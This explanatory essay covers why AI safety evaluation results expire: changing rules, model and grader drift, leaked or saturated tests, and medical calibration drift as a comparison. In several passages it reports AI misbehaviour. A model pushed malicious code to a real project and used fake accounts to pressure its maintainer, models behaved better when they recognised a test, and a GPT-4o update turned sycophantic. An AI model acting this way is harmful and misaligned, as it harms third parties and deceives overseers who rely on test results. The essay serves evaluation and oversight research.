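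Rare harms are a separate problem that better consent wouldn't solve. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies. They calculated that they could rule out only those that occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000, assuming their search would find anything that appeared at least ten times. At 100 million replies a day, a failure just below that rate would happen nearly 3,000 times daily.

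Testers could find more failures by picking out the conversations most likely to go wrong, then weighting the results to correct for that choice. The arithmetic is the same as with the teenagers, except that here the sample is uneven on purpose. But this method can only find failures that existing conversations can trigger. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users will not yet have asked for it, so specialists still have to invent those requests.

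## When the standard of acceptable behaviour changes

A result can become outdated even if the system, its users and the stored conversations stay the same. Suppose the chatbot company rewrites its rules on self-harm a year after launch. The old rules required the chatbot to avoid describing methods, give a helpline number and keep replies under 200 words. The new rules drop the word limit and add a requirement to encourage people to talk to someone they trust.

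The company regrades the replies from its 2,000 launch conversations under the new rules. Of the 25 conversations that originally failed, five failed only because the replies were too long, so they now pass. Of the 1,975 that passed, 25 now fail because the replies never suggest talking to anyone. That makes 20 + 25 = 45 failures, or 2.25%, which is over the company's 2% limit. The original 1.25% failure rate is still correct under the old rules, but the company can no longer cite it as evidence that the chatbot meets its standard.

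A behavioural standard can change because legislators pass a law, a developer revises its rules, or the public or experts come to see some conduct differently.

### A law with a start date

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of real people into nude or sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the ban, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, so developers had 131 days' notice. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

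An image that a tester obtained from a general-purpose image generator in November could therefore be evidence of a banned product in December. The image may already have been illegal under other laws in November, but it didn't breach this ban then.

Old test results may not show whether such a generator complies. If a developer didn't design its system to make these images, the ban applies only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. A grader can look at a stored image and judge how realistic it is, but can't see whether the person consented. A single attempt per prompt also says little about reproducibility. If a prompt gets past the safeguards one time in ten, one attempt will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 20 attempts will reveal it at least once with a probability of

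1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

The legal standard can also rise without an amendment. Under the regulation's introductory paragraphs, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A filter that meets this test in 2026 may fail it in 2028 if other companies have built better ones. The current interpretation is also provisional, since the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

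### A developer rewrites its own rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganized it under five values: doing what people actually intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, protecting people's ability to make their own choices, and caring about them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover.

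Most earlier test results probably remain valid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the "red line" principles unchanged. Results from tests of those principles don't need regrading just because the document has a new structure.

Other results, such as those on style, are less likely to stay valid. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the spec that made a warm and empathetic style the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version removes most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. A curt reply to someone who likes curt replies might therefore have failed under the earlier version and pass now.

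The new version also contains requirements that could turn old passes into failures. Mowshowitz notes that a model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. Unless explicitly told otherwise, it must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. If an agent deleted files in an old test because it assumed they were fake, a grader may now have to fail it.

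A model can score poorly under the new Spec without having got worse. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anyone who claims that a model "follows the Model Spec" should therefore say which dated version they mean. Even then, the standard may not be completely fixed, because the new version's instruction to follow relevant social norms will require different behaviour if those norms change.

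### Changes of opinion are harder to date

Changes in public opinion have no clear start date, so researchers must infer them by comparing how people judge the same material at different times. Text that annotators have labelled as abusive or acceptable is best suited to this, but most studies that cover several years also measure something other than the change in opinion.

*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) comes close to a proper retest. It compares labels that annotators produced in 2017, 2022 and 2023 for online comments from a single collection. But different people labelled the comments each time, and the 2023 annotators were experts. The 2023 round also covered only 50 comments. If the labels on ten of them had changed, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

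A change of annotators can be mistaken for a change of opinion, just as a change in the mix of users can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people's identities and beliefs affect which posts they consider toxic.

Researchers have also tested how well abuse-detecting software works on newer text. They usually train a classifier on a random part of a dataset and test it on the rest, which, as *No Time Like the Present* (2022) points out, wrongly assumes that language stays the same. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared this method with training on older posts and testing on newer ones. It measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of abuse a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On a dataset spanning two years, testing on newer posts gave an F1 17.8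 points lower for abusive posts and 1.8 points higher for acceptable posts than with a random split. The classifiers generally missed more abuse in newer posts, though on one dataset their F1 for abusive posts rose by 1.2 points.

The effect also occurs outside abuse detection. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) tested several kinds of text classifier on three datasets. On one of them, the best classifier's performance fell by more than 10% on text from five years later and by more than 15% on text from five years earlier. The losses on the other two were modest.

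These figures show that old examples become less useful for classifying new text, but they don't show that people's standards have changed. New slang and new topics can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. And if annotators labelled a whole dataset at one time, the labels on its early and late texts reflect opinions from the same period, so a change in opinion can't have caused the fall in accuracy.

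To measure a change of opinion, researchers would have to give the same texts and instructions to similar panels several years apart, ideally with some people serving on both. Until someone does this for chatbot replies, a company has no good basis for assuming that changes in opinion make its results go out of date at any particular rate.

### A property that the tests didn't measure

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognized this as a possible safety problem that could affect people's mental health and encourage emotional dependence or risky behaviour.

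Researchers already knew about sycophancy, and OpenAI had discussed it, but the company's release tests did not measure it. The update could therefore pass those tests and still be unfit for release. The public reaction changed how much sycophancy mattered to the decision, and grading the existing tests more carefully would not have shown how sycophantic the update was.

Regrading old transcripts for sycophancy would probably not have helped much either. A test made up of programming problems and requests for dangerous information gives the model few opportunities to endorse a bad idea. A better test presents the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's. If the model praises the user's plan and criticizes the rival's, it is responding to who wrote the plan. A single stored reply can't reveal this, because praise might be an honest opinion.

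Sometimes testers also have to redefine what they are measuring. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can exploit human evaluators' quirks to make its answers look better without improving them. If a company defines helpfulness as how much raters like a reply, flattery will raise the score. New prompts won't fix this while raters use that definition. The company could instead define helpfulness by whether the advice is sound, but it would have to start a new series of scores because the old ones measured something different.

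### When regrading is enough

The right remedy depends less on who changed the standard than on what the new standard requires:

| New requirement | Can testers regrade old transcripts? | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest talking to a trusted person in replies about self-harm | Yes | Nothing |
| Treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test | Yes, if the tasks allowed damage and the logs record it | New tasks if they didn't |
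| Don't delegate a forbidden action | Only if the agent could delegate | Tasks with several agents |
| Don't make intimate images of real people without consent | Partly | Records of consent and repeated attempts |
| Don't be sycophantic | Rarely | Paired prompts and a broader definition |

Regrading old transcripts under the new rule works if the old prompts gave the system a real opportunity to break that rule and the stored record contains everything the rule depends on. The system in use must also be the one that produced the transcripts. Otherwise the company learns only how an older product would have done under the new rule.

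Testers should therefore start by counting the conversations in which the failure could occur. Suppose only ten of the 2,000 conversations involve a user with a bad plan, and the chatbot responds well to all ten. The company should report no failures in ten, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Reporting "no failures in 2,000" would be misleading. If none of the conversations involved a bad plan, the company would also find no failures, but the test would not show how the chatbot responds to bad plans.

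New cases can be hard to obtain. Testers can't freely try to produce child sexual abuse material, for instance. The European Union exempts red-teaming for this purpose only where national law provides a defence.

### Scoring under both standards

Once the company has adopted its new rules on self-harm, it will train later versions of the chatbot to follow them. If it then publishes only each version's score under the rules of the day, nobody can separate changes in the chatbot from changes in the rules. It can avoid this by giving both versions the same 2,000 conversations and grading all the replies under both sets of rules:

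| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Current version | 0.90% | 1.50% |

A reader who saw only the figure published at launch and the current one would think the failure rate had risen from 1.25% to 1.5%. But the current version did better under both sets of rules. The rise of 0.25 points combines a stricter standard with a better system:

(2.25 − 1.25) + (1.50 − 2.25) = 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25

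The company could also measure the system's improvement under the old rules, where it is only 0.35 points. The change in rules would then account for the other 0.60 points. The improvement is larger under the new rules because the company trained the current version to follow them. Neither split is more correct, and the company can avoid choosing between them by publishing all four figures.

Grading the same replies under both sets of rules also measures the effect of the rule change more precisely. In the launch conversations, 25 replies went from pass to fail and five from fail to pass, an estimated increase in the failure rate of about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Two separate samples of 2,000 conversations would have given a range of 0.2 to 1.8. The chatbot's improvement is less certain, because the current version has only seven fewer failures than the launch version under the old rules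 and 15 fewer under the new ones.

The same graders should apply both sets of rules. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) had new annotators relabel three collections of toxic text under a more detailed scheme. The relabelling showed that a text could deserve different labels in different contexts, and that the new scheme didn't necessarily make annotators agree more. Suppose today's graders apply the old rules to the launch replies and find 35 failures instead of the original 25. Half of the apparent one-point effect of the new rules would then come from the change of graders. Automated graders can also change, so they need the same check.

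Double scoring won't always show which version is better. If the current version follows the new rules by writing longer replies, it may break the old 200-word limit more often. It would then score better under the new standard and worse under the old one. The company would have to explain which rules caused the difference and why it had changed them.

### Who should decide what counts as acceptable?

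If a standard simply follows opinion, worse behaviour can become acceptable. Users might get used to flattery and the company might relax its rules to match, so that each new model flatters more than the last and still passes. A company is most tempted to relax its rules when it also has to pass the test, because changing a rule is easier than fixing a model.

Scoring models under the old standard can't stop a company from adopting a looser one, but it exposes the change. It also lets outsiders continue a test that the developer has abandoned. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed a section on loving humanity as if it were a matter of style. A critic who agrees could keep grading new models against that section and publish the results.

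A standard that never changes has the opposite problem, because it preserves the views of whoever wrote or applied it. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes a collection of 10,000 posts from the social network Parler that 112 students labelled for hate speech. They agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of .44. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so these figures imply that chance alone would have given about 50%. In another collection, three trained annotators, all women, reviewed each post. People who use a benchmark built on either group's labels will still be applying that group's judgements in other countries and later decades.

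Expert opinion can also be a poor fixed standard. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A test based on that classification might have failed a chatbot for telling a gay teenager that nothing was wrong with them.

I think the company should keep the old standard for measuring change and use the current one for decisions. It would still have to decide whose opinions define the current standard. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends studying how judgements vary between people instead of reducing them to a majority vote. If 90% of one group accept a reply and only 40% of another do, an average of 65% hides the disagreement.

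Opinion should also count for more with some rules than with others. A company can reasonably let users' tastes decide how formal its chatbot is. But its rule about trusted people rests on a belief about what helps someone at risk of self-harm, so users getting bored with the advice wouldn't be a reason to drop it. The company should record why it adopted each rule, so that when opinion changes it can check whether the reason still holds.

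## When the system changes or the test wears out

Regrading old replies is useful only while the company still sells the chatbot that wrote them, and a retest is useful only if the test still works as well as it did the first time. The chatbot and the test can each change while keeping the same name.

### Different systems under one name

*Version Drift*, an essay on this problem, explains how a system can change while its name stays the same. The change can come from:

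- Weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some providers sell dated versions, which stay fixed, alongside names like "latest", which they redirect to each new release. A customer who uses the "latest" name can get a new model without doing anything.
- The system prompt, a company's standing instructions to the model. Adding "keep answers short" to a chatbot's prompt might remove the helpline number from some of its replies about self-harm.
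- Tools. A chatbot that gains web search can repeat advice from pages that no tester has seen.
- Memory. Notes from earlier conversations can change the reply to an identical message.
- Safety filters, which block dangerous requests or replies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, mentions an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filtering that the company hadn't noticed earlier.
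- Learning during use, in which conversations with users alter the weights themselves.

Learning during use would be the hardest change to handle, because the system would never have a fixed version to test. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write attack software. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it may gradually stop refusing, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. Constant retesting wouldn't fully solve this, because the assistant could also learn from the tests. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may change from its tested state and retesting it when it exceeds the limit. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI thought such learning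 was still some way off for frontier models.

For today's systems, a company can at least record every part of the configuration and use dated versions where they exist. Even a fixed version can give different answers to the same request, so *Version Drift* recommends repeated trials.

### An age check that stopped giving ages

A November 2026 study of age estimation shows how hard these changes can be to notice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could recognize children by their speech, so that a product could apply the right safeguards. The study used recordings of 278 American children under 13 and asked the models, for each recording, whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. Depending on the model and the recordings,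 between 2.5% and 42.5% of answers wrongly put a child over 13.

The researchers also found three failures they hadn't been looking for. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first estimated the ages of children between five and ten at 36.8 on average, and described their voices as those of mature adults. The researchers spent months testing explanations such as background noise. The actual cause was that the software library used to send the recordings encoded each one twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters. With a newer version of the library, the estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

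In May 2026, OpenAI retired one of the models in the study, GPT-4o Audio Preview, and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused both yes-or-no questions on all 924 attempts at each, and it never gave an age. On the recordings that both models received, the old model had already refused 94% of the over-13 questions, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The old model had answered nearly all the questions about another set of recordings, but the researchers never tried the new model on those. They also can't rule out that a second technical fault kept the recordings from reaching gpt-audio. Even so, a company that had validated its age check on the old model could not have assumed that the check still worked.

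Finally, the models contradicted themselves. In 3.2% of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model put the same speaker over 18 but not over 13.

Of the three failures, only the replaced model caused results to expire, since the encoding fault and the contradictions made results unreliable from the start. None of the three produced an error message, so a company that monitored only for errors would have missed them all.

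Stewart and colleagues advise companies to "treat certification as perishable". Because the provider can replace the model without notice, a claim of compliance should name the exact model endpoint and the test date, and the company should repeat the test regularly. They also recommend testing the whole path from the recording to the answer. It would be sensible to add a small daily check. A company that retests every three months would take about six weeks on average to discover that the model had been replaced. If it also tested the model every morning on ten recordings of children of known ages, it would find out within a day if the model had stopped answering.

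### Why "safe because incapable" expires first

A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, that it wouldn't try to, or that safeguards would stop it. The first argument is attractive because it avoids the difficult problem of predicting what a capable model would choose to do. But it is likely to become invalid soonest, because the main purpose of the next release is to make the model more capable.

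Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an argument of this kind. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it was sufficiently aware of its own situation and could act as covertly as the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. DeepMind will therefore be building many of the abilities that its argument relies on the model not having. The review asks for a justified period of validity and a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

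The review also notes that Gemini's model card applies test results to untested models. If one model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. This assumption is reasonable only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress DeepMind makes between tests.

The argument could also fail earlier than DeepMind expects if causing severe harm takes less ability than it assumes. The review cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth.

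In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, then adds claims about the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that misalignment in its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. In 2025, METR had also cited limited abilities when it agreed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, posed a low risk of sabotage.

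A judgement like this needs to be renewed often. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by the October review, on 9 June. Its evaluation of the successor, Mythos 5.1, appeared 12 weeks later, seven weeks before the October review came out. Although the review was right about July, readers in October also needed to know about the newer model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

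The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence of what can happen when practical obstacles are the main thing holding a model back. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the behaviour by placing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

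GPT-5.5 never did, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm to others. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8, which also mostly cited obstacles, tried in 8% of runs, compared with 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing ability may partly explain these increases. The evidence is imperfect because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. But GPT-5.5's perfect score was clearly a poor predictor of its successors' behavior.

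Claims that a model can't do something don't all expire quickly. If a company keeps an old model with the same tools and access, the model's abilities should stay much the same. Claims about safeguards or good behaviour can also fail when a model becomes more capable, but developers are trying to preserve good behaviour, whereas they want models to become able to do more.

### How examiners find worn-out questions

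Tests of people wear out too. A question about sending a fax was once an easy test of office knowledge, but today it may mostly measure age, a change called item drift. Questions also wear out through exposure, as more people see them and pass on the answers. In 1994, employees of the test-preparation company Kaplan were sent to take the new computer version of the GRE, an American graduate-school exam, and memorized many of the questions. ETS, which owns the exam, briefly suspended the computer version. Examiners now limit exposure by keeping large stocks of questions and capping how often each one appears.

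To detect drift, examiners repeat some questions, called anchor items, from one year to the next. If the success rate on one anchor rises, the item may have become easier or the new candidates may be better, so the examiners have to compare it with the other anchors.

In an invented exam, the typical anchor goes from 60% correct answers to 65%, while one question goes from 50% to 80%. Percentages are a poor scale for comparing these changes, since a question that most people already answer correctly has little room to improve. Examiners therefore often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers:

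typical anchor: ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.21

suspect question: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.39

If results on the suspect question had changed only as much as results on the others, about 55% of the new candidates would have answered it correctly. The examiners should find out why 80% did, and exclude the question when they use the anchors to compare the two years.

This method relies on most of the anchors staying stable. If they all leak at once, every question becomes easier by a similar amount, and the examiners will conclude that the candidates have improved.

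### Leaked questions

AI tests are especially likely to leak in full. A human candidate remembers a few questions, but a developer can unintentionally train a model on an entire published test, including the answers.

Testers can detect such a leak with the help of an older model. Imagine that a company writes 500 new questions to match 500 public ones. A model from before the public test existed scores 60% on the public questions and 58% on the new ones, so the two sets are about equally hard. A recent model scores 90% and 70%. Its extra advantage on the public questions is

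(90 − 70) − (60 − 58) = 18 points

With sets of this size, the true difference is plausibly between about 10 and 26 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The recent model may have trained on the leaked questions or on very similar exercises. Either way, 70% is the better estimate of how well it will do on unfamiliar questions.

A private safety test can wear out in a similar way when the developer trains on its failures. The chatbot company's launch test found 25 conversations that its chatbot handled badly, and the company might naturally train the next version on them. That version might then pass all 2,000 test conversations. Ordinarily, no failures in 2,000 would suggest a true failure rate below about 0.15%. But the company may have fixed those 25 conversations without fixing the weaknesses they revealed, and the chatbot could still mishandle 1% of new ones. The company shouldn't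 use the same conversations for both training and testing.

### Tests that become too easy

A test can also wear out because systems get too good at it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A claim that AI couldn't solve such puzzles lasted eight months at most. The 30-point gap between the two setups also shows that new software can make the same model much more capable.

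A test is saturated when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer separate them. The scores are still correct, but they don't set an upper limit on what the systems can do, so they can't support a claim that a system cannot do something. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the system's upper limit. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone.

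Evaluators then have to rely on other evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, notes that most of the autonomy tests had saturated, leaving a survey of 16 employees as the main evidence about what the models could do. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Such informed judgement may well be right, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and much of it comes from the company under review.

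Tests of safeguards go out of date for a different reason, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the developer keep testing after release, and forecasts the risk only about a month ahead.

### Graders that change

When a language model does the grading, its provider can replace it without notice, just as with the model being tested. Even a small change in the grader matters if failures are rare.

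For example, a grader might catch 90% of bad replies and wrongly flag 0.2% of good ones. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1.25%, the grader will report

0.90 × 1.25% + 0.002 × 98.75% = 1.32%

A stricter replacement also catches 90% of bad replies but flags 1% of good ones. It will report

0.90 × 1.25% + 0.01 × 98.75% = 2.11%

The product now appears to exceed its 2% limit, though it hasn't changed. The company can catch this by testing every new grader on the same set of replies that people have already graded. Out of 1,000 good replies, the old grader would flag about two and the new one about ten.

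The rules for counting results need the same care. In one condition of the age-estimation study, GPT-4o wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers. Many other attempts produced no answer because of refusals and technical errors. If a product treats the speakers in those attempts as children, the error rate is 14.7%, and if it treats them as adults, the rate is 80.1%. A company that changed this rule between two tests could report a large improvement or decline even if the model stayed the same.

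### Models that recognize a test

Some models behave better when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 17 models, using harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks under eight conditions. The simplest condition gave the models no hint that they were being tested. Another announced a formal evaluation in their instructions and explained how it worked. Others added background information about safety testing, a memory of five earlier test exchanges or a memory of five ordinary conversations. Two of these also falsely suggested that no test was taking place.

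A separate language model read each model's written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned being tested. The figures below are for one of the benchmarks, which contains 313 forbidden requests:

| Model | Safe replies, no hint | Safe replies, test announced | Mentions of a test, no hint | Mentions of a test, test announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 3% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 0% | 74% |
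| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 6% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The effect was generally stronger in larger models. Fan and colleagues report that it was also stronger in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But they compared only three pairs of models, and in the DeepSeek pair, mentions of a test rose more in V3, the non-reasoning model. Announcing a test also makes it much easier to recognize than usual. Without a hint, no model mentioned a test in more than 12% of its responses.

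The results with memory matter most for retesting. Fan and colleagues found that models with a memory of recent tests were 2.3 times as likely to recognize another one, and that their safety scores were 19% higher. Recognition may not fully explain the higher scores. Llama 3.3's share of safe replies rose from 5% to 23% although it never mentioned a test, so it may have been imitating its earlier refusals. Either way, a system that remembers its last test takes the next one under different conditions. Testers can clear its memory first, but they will then learn less about the version people use, which keeps its memory.

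AISI's results raise the same problem in much newer models. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models mentioned it much more often and also behaved much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

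If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, test results can understate how often it fails in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks the rules in ten of 1,000 test runs, a rate of 1%, but recognizes 900 of the runs as tests and breaks no rules in those. All ten failures then come from the other 100 runs, a rate of 10%. If the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, 10% is the better estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

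Testers should therefore report results separately for runs with and without signs that the model recognised the test, though its written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it did. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, compared with 2% of runs in which it had raised the possibility unprompted. The question may have prompted some of the later answers.

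Test recognition doesn't increase with every new model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found less unprompted recognition in a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, since the model may do things to a target it takes to be simulated that it wouldn't do to a real person. But during the July incident, Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated and attacked it. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that nothing in the test is real.

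### Run the test again or replace it

A rerun is enough when the system has changed but the test still works. If the test has worn out, running it again will only repeat its error:

| What has changed | Will the same test do? | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, system prompt or filters | Yes | A rerun on the current configuration |
| Tools or memory | Partly | A rerun, plus cases that use the new feature |
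| Grader | Yes | The stored replies, graded again |
| A few questions have leaked or drifted | Yes, without those questions | Replacements for them |
| The whole test has leaked, or the developer has trained on it | No | New questions, kept private |
| The best systems get nearly full marks | No, if the claim is about inability | Harder tasks |
| The model recognizes the test | No | More realistic cases, such as replayed conversations |
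| People have found new ways to misuse the system | No | New attempts by specialists |

Testers may not know which of these has happened, so before they trust a good result they should check that the test can still detect a flawed system. The chatbot company could keep a copy of its chatbot with the rules on self-harm removed from the system prompt, and test it in every round. If this flawed copy starts to pass, the company should suspect the grader, the questions or the software that delivers them.

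When the company replaces its test, it should link the old and new tests by running the launch version of its chatbot on both. *Version Drift* recommends combining a frozen set of anchor cases with a changing set of new ones. The company might keep 500 of its 2,000 conversations fixed and private, and replace the other 1,500 each year. But at a failure rate of 1.25%, 500 typical conversations would contain only about six failures, which is enough to reveal only a large change. The company should therefore include a high proportion of difficult conversations in the anchor set, even though the failure rate on the anchors will then be a poor estimate of the rate among real users.

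## Estimating how fast a result goes stale

A company may know which changes would invalidate its results and still not know how often to check for them. To choose a testing schedule that is affordable but not reckless, it needs some idea of how quickly results become invalid. Some of the longest records of this come from medicine, where hospitals use formulas to predict patients' risks and later find out what happened to the patients.

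### Medical predictions that drifted

EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how it fared on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. The ratio of predicted to actual deaths therefore rose from 1.37 to 2.71, an average growth rate of

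ln(2.71 / 1.37) / 10 = 0.07 a year

Statisticians call this growing gap between predicted and actual rates calibration drift. Surgery had become safer while patients had grown older. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found the same gap among British patients in their seventies. Their average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6% between 2002 and 2016, while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

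Yet EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 79% to 85% of the time, with no systematic decline over the decade. As with outdated test norms, the ranking stayed useful after the numbers had become misleading, but the chatbot company's 2% limit depends on the numbers themselves.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) saw a similar pattern in models that predict kidney injury among hospital patients. They used several methods, including neural networks, to build the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tracked their performance until 2012. The models' ranking of patients by risk stayed fairly stable, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the actual injury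 rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The researchers recommend updating such models when they drift rapidly, not only on a fixed annual or biannual schedule.

A formula that replaces an outdated one can also be wrong. EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2011, and *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* tested both formulas on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital soon afterwards. Mortality was 2.4%, while one version of the old formula gave a median risk of 10.7% and the new formula gave 1.6%. The new formula may underestimate risk by less than these figures suggest, because a few very sick patients pull the average risk above the median.

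Drift can also be too small to matter. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that calibration had shifted for some delirium and sepsis models, but that the models were still as useful for clinical decisions. Estimating how long a result stays valid therefore requires deciding how much drift is acceptable for the decision it informs, as well as measuring the drift rate.

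### How often AI services change

EuroSCORE stayed the same while the patients changed, but an AI provider can also change the system itself without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect this. Before producing each word or part of a word, a language model assigns a probability to every candidate. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities means that the model or the software running it has changed.

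They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, which is 0.86 per service per year, or about 0.07 a month. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, but OpenAI's services accounted for only 6.9 of those years, so its true rate could be as high as 0.4 a year. The method doesn't show what effect a change had. New hardware, for example, might alter the probabilities slightly without affecting any refusals.

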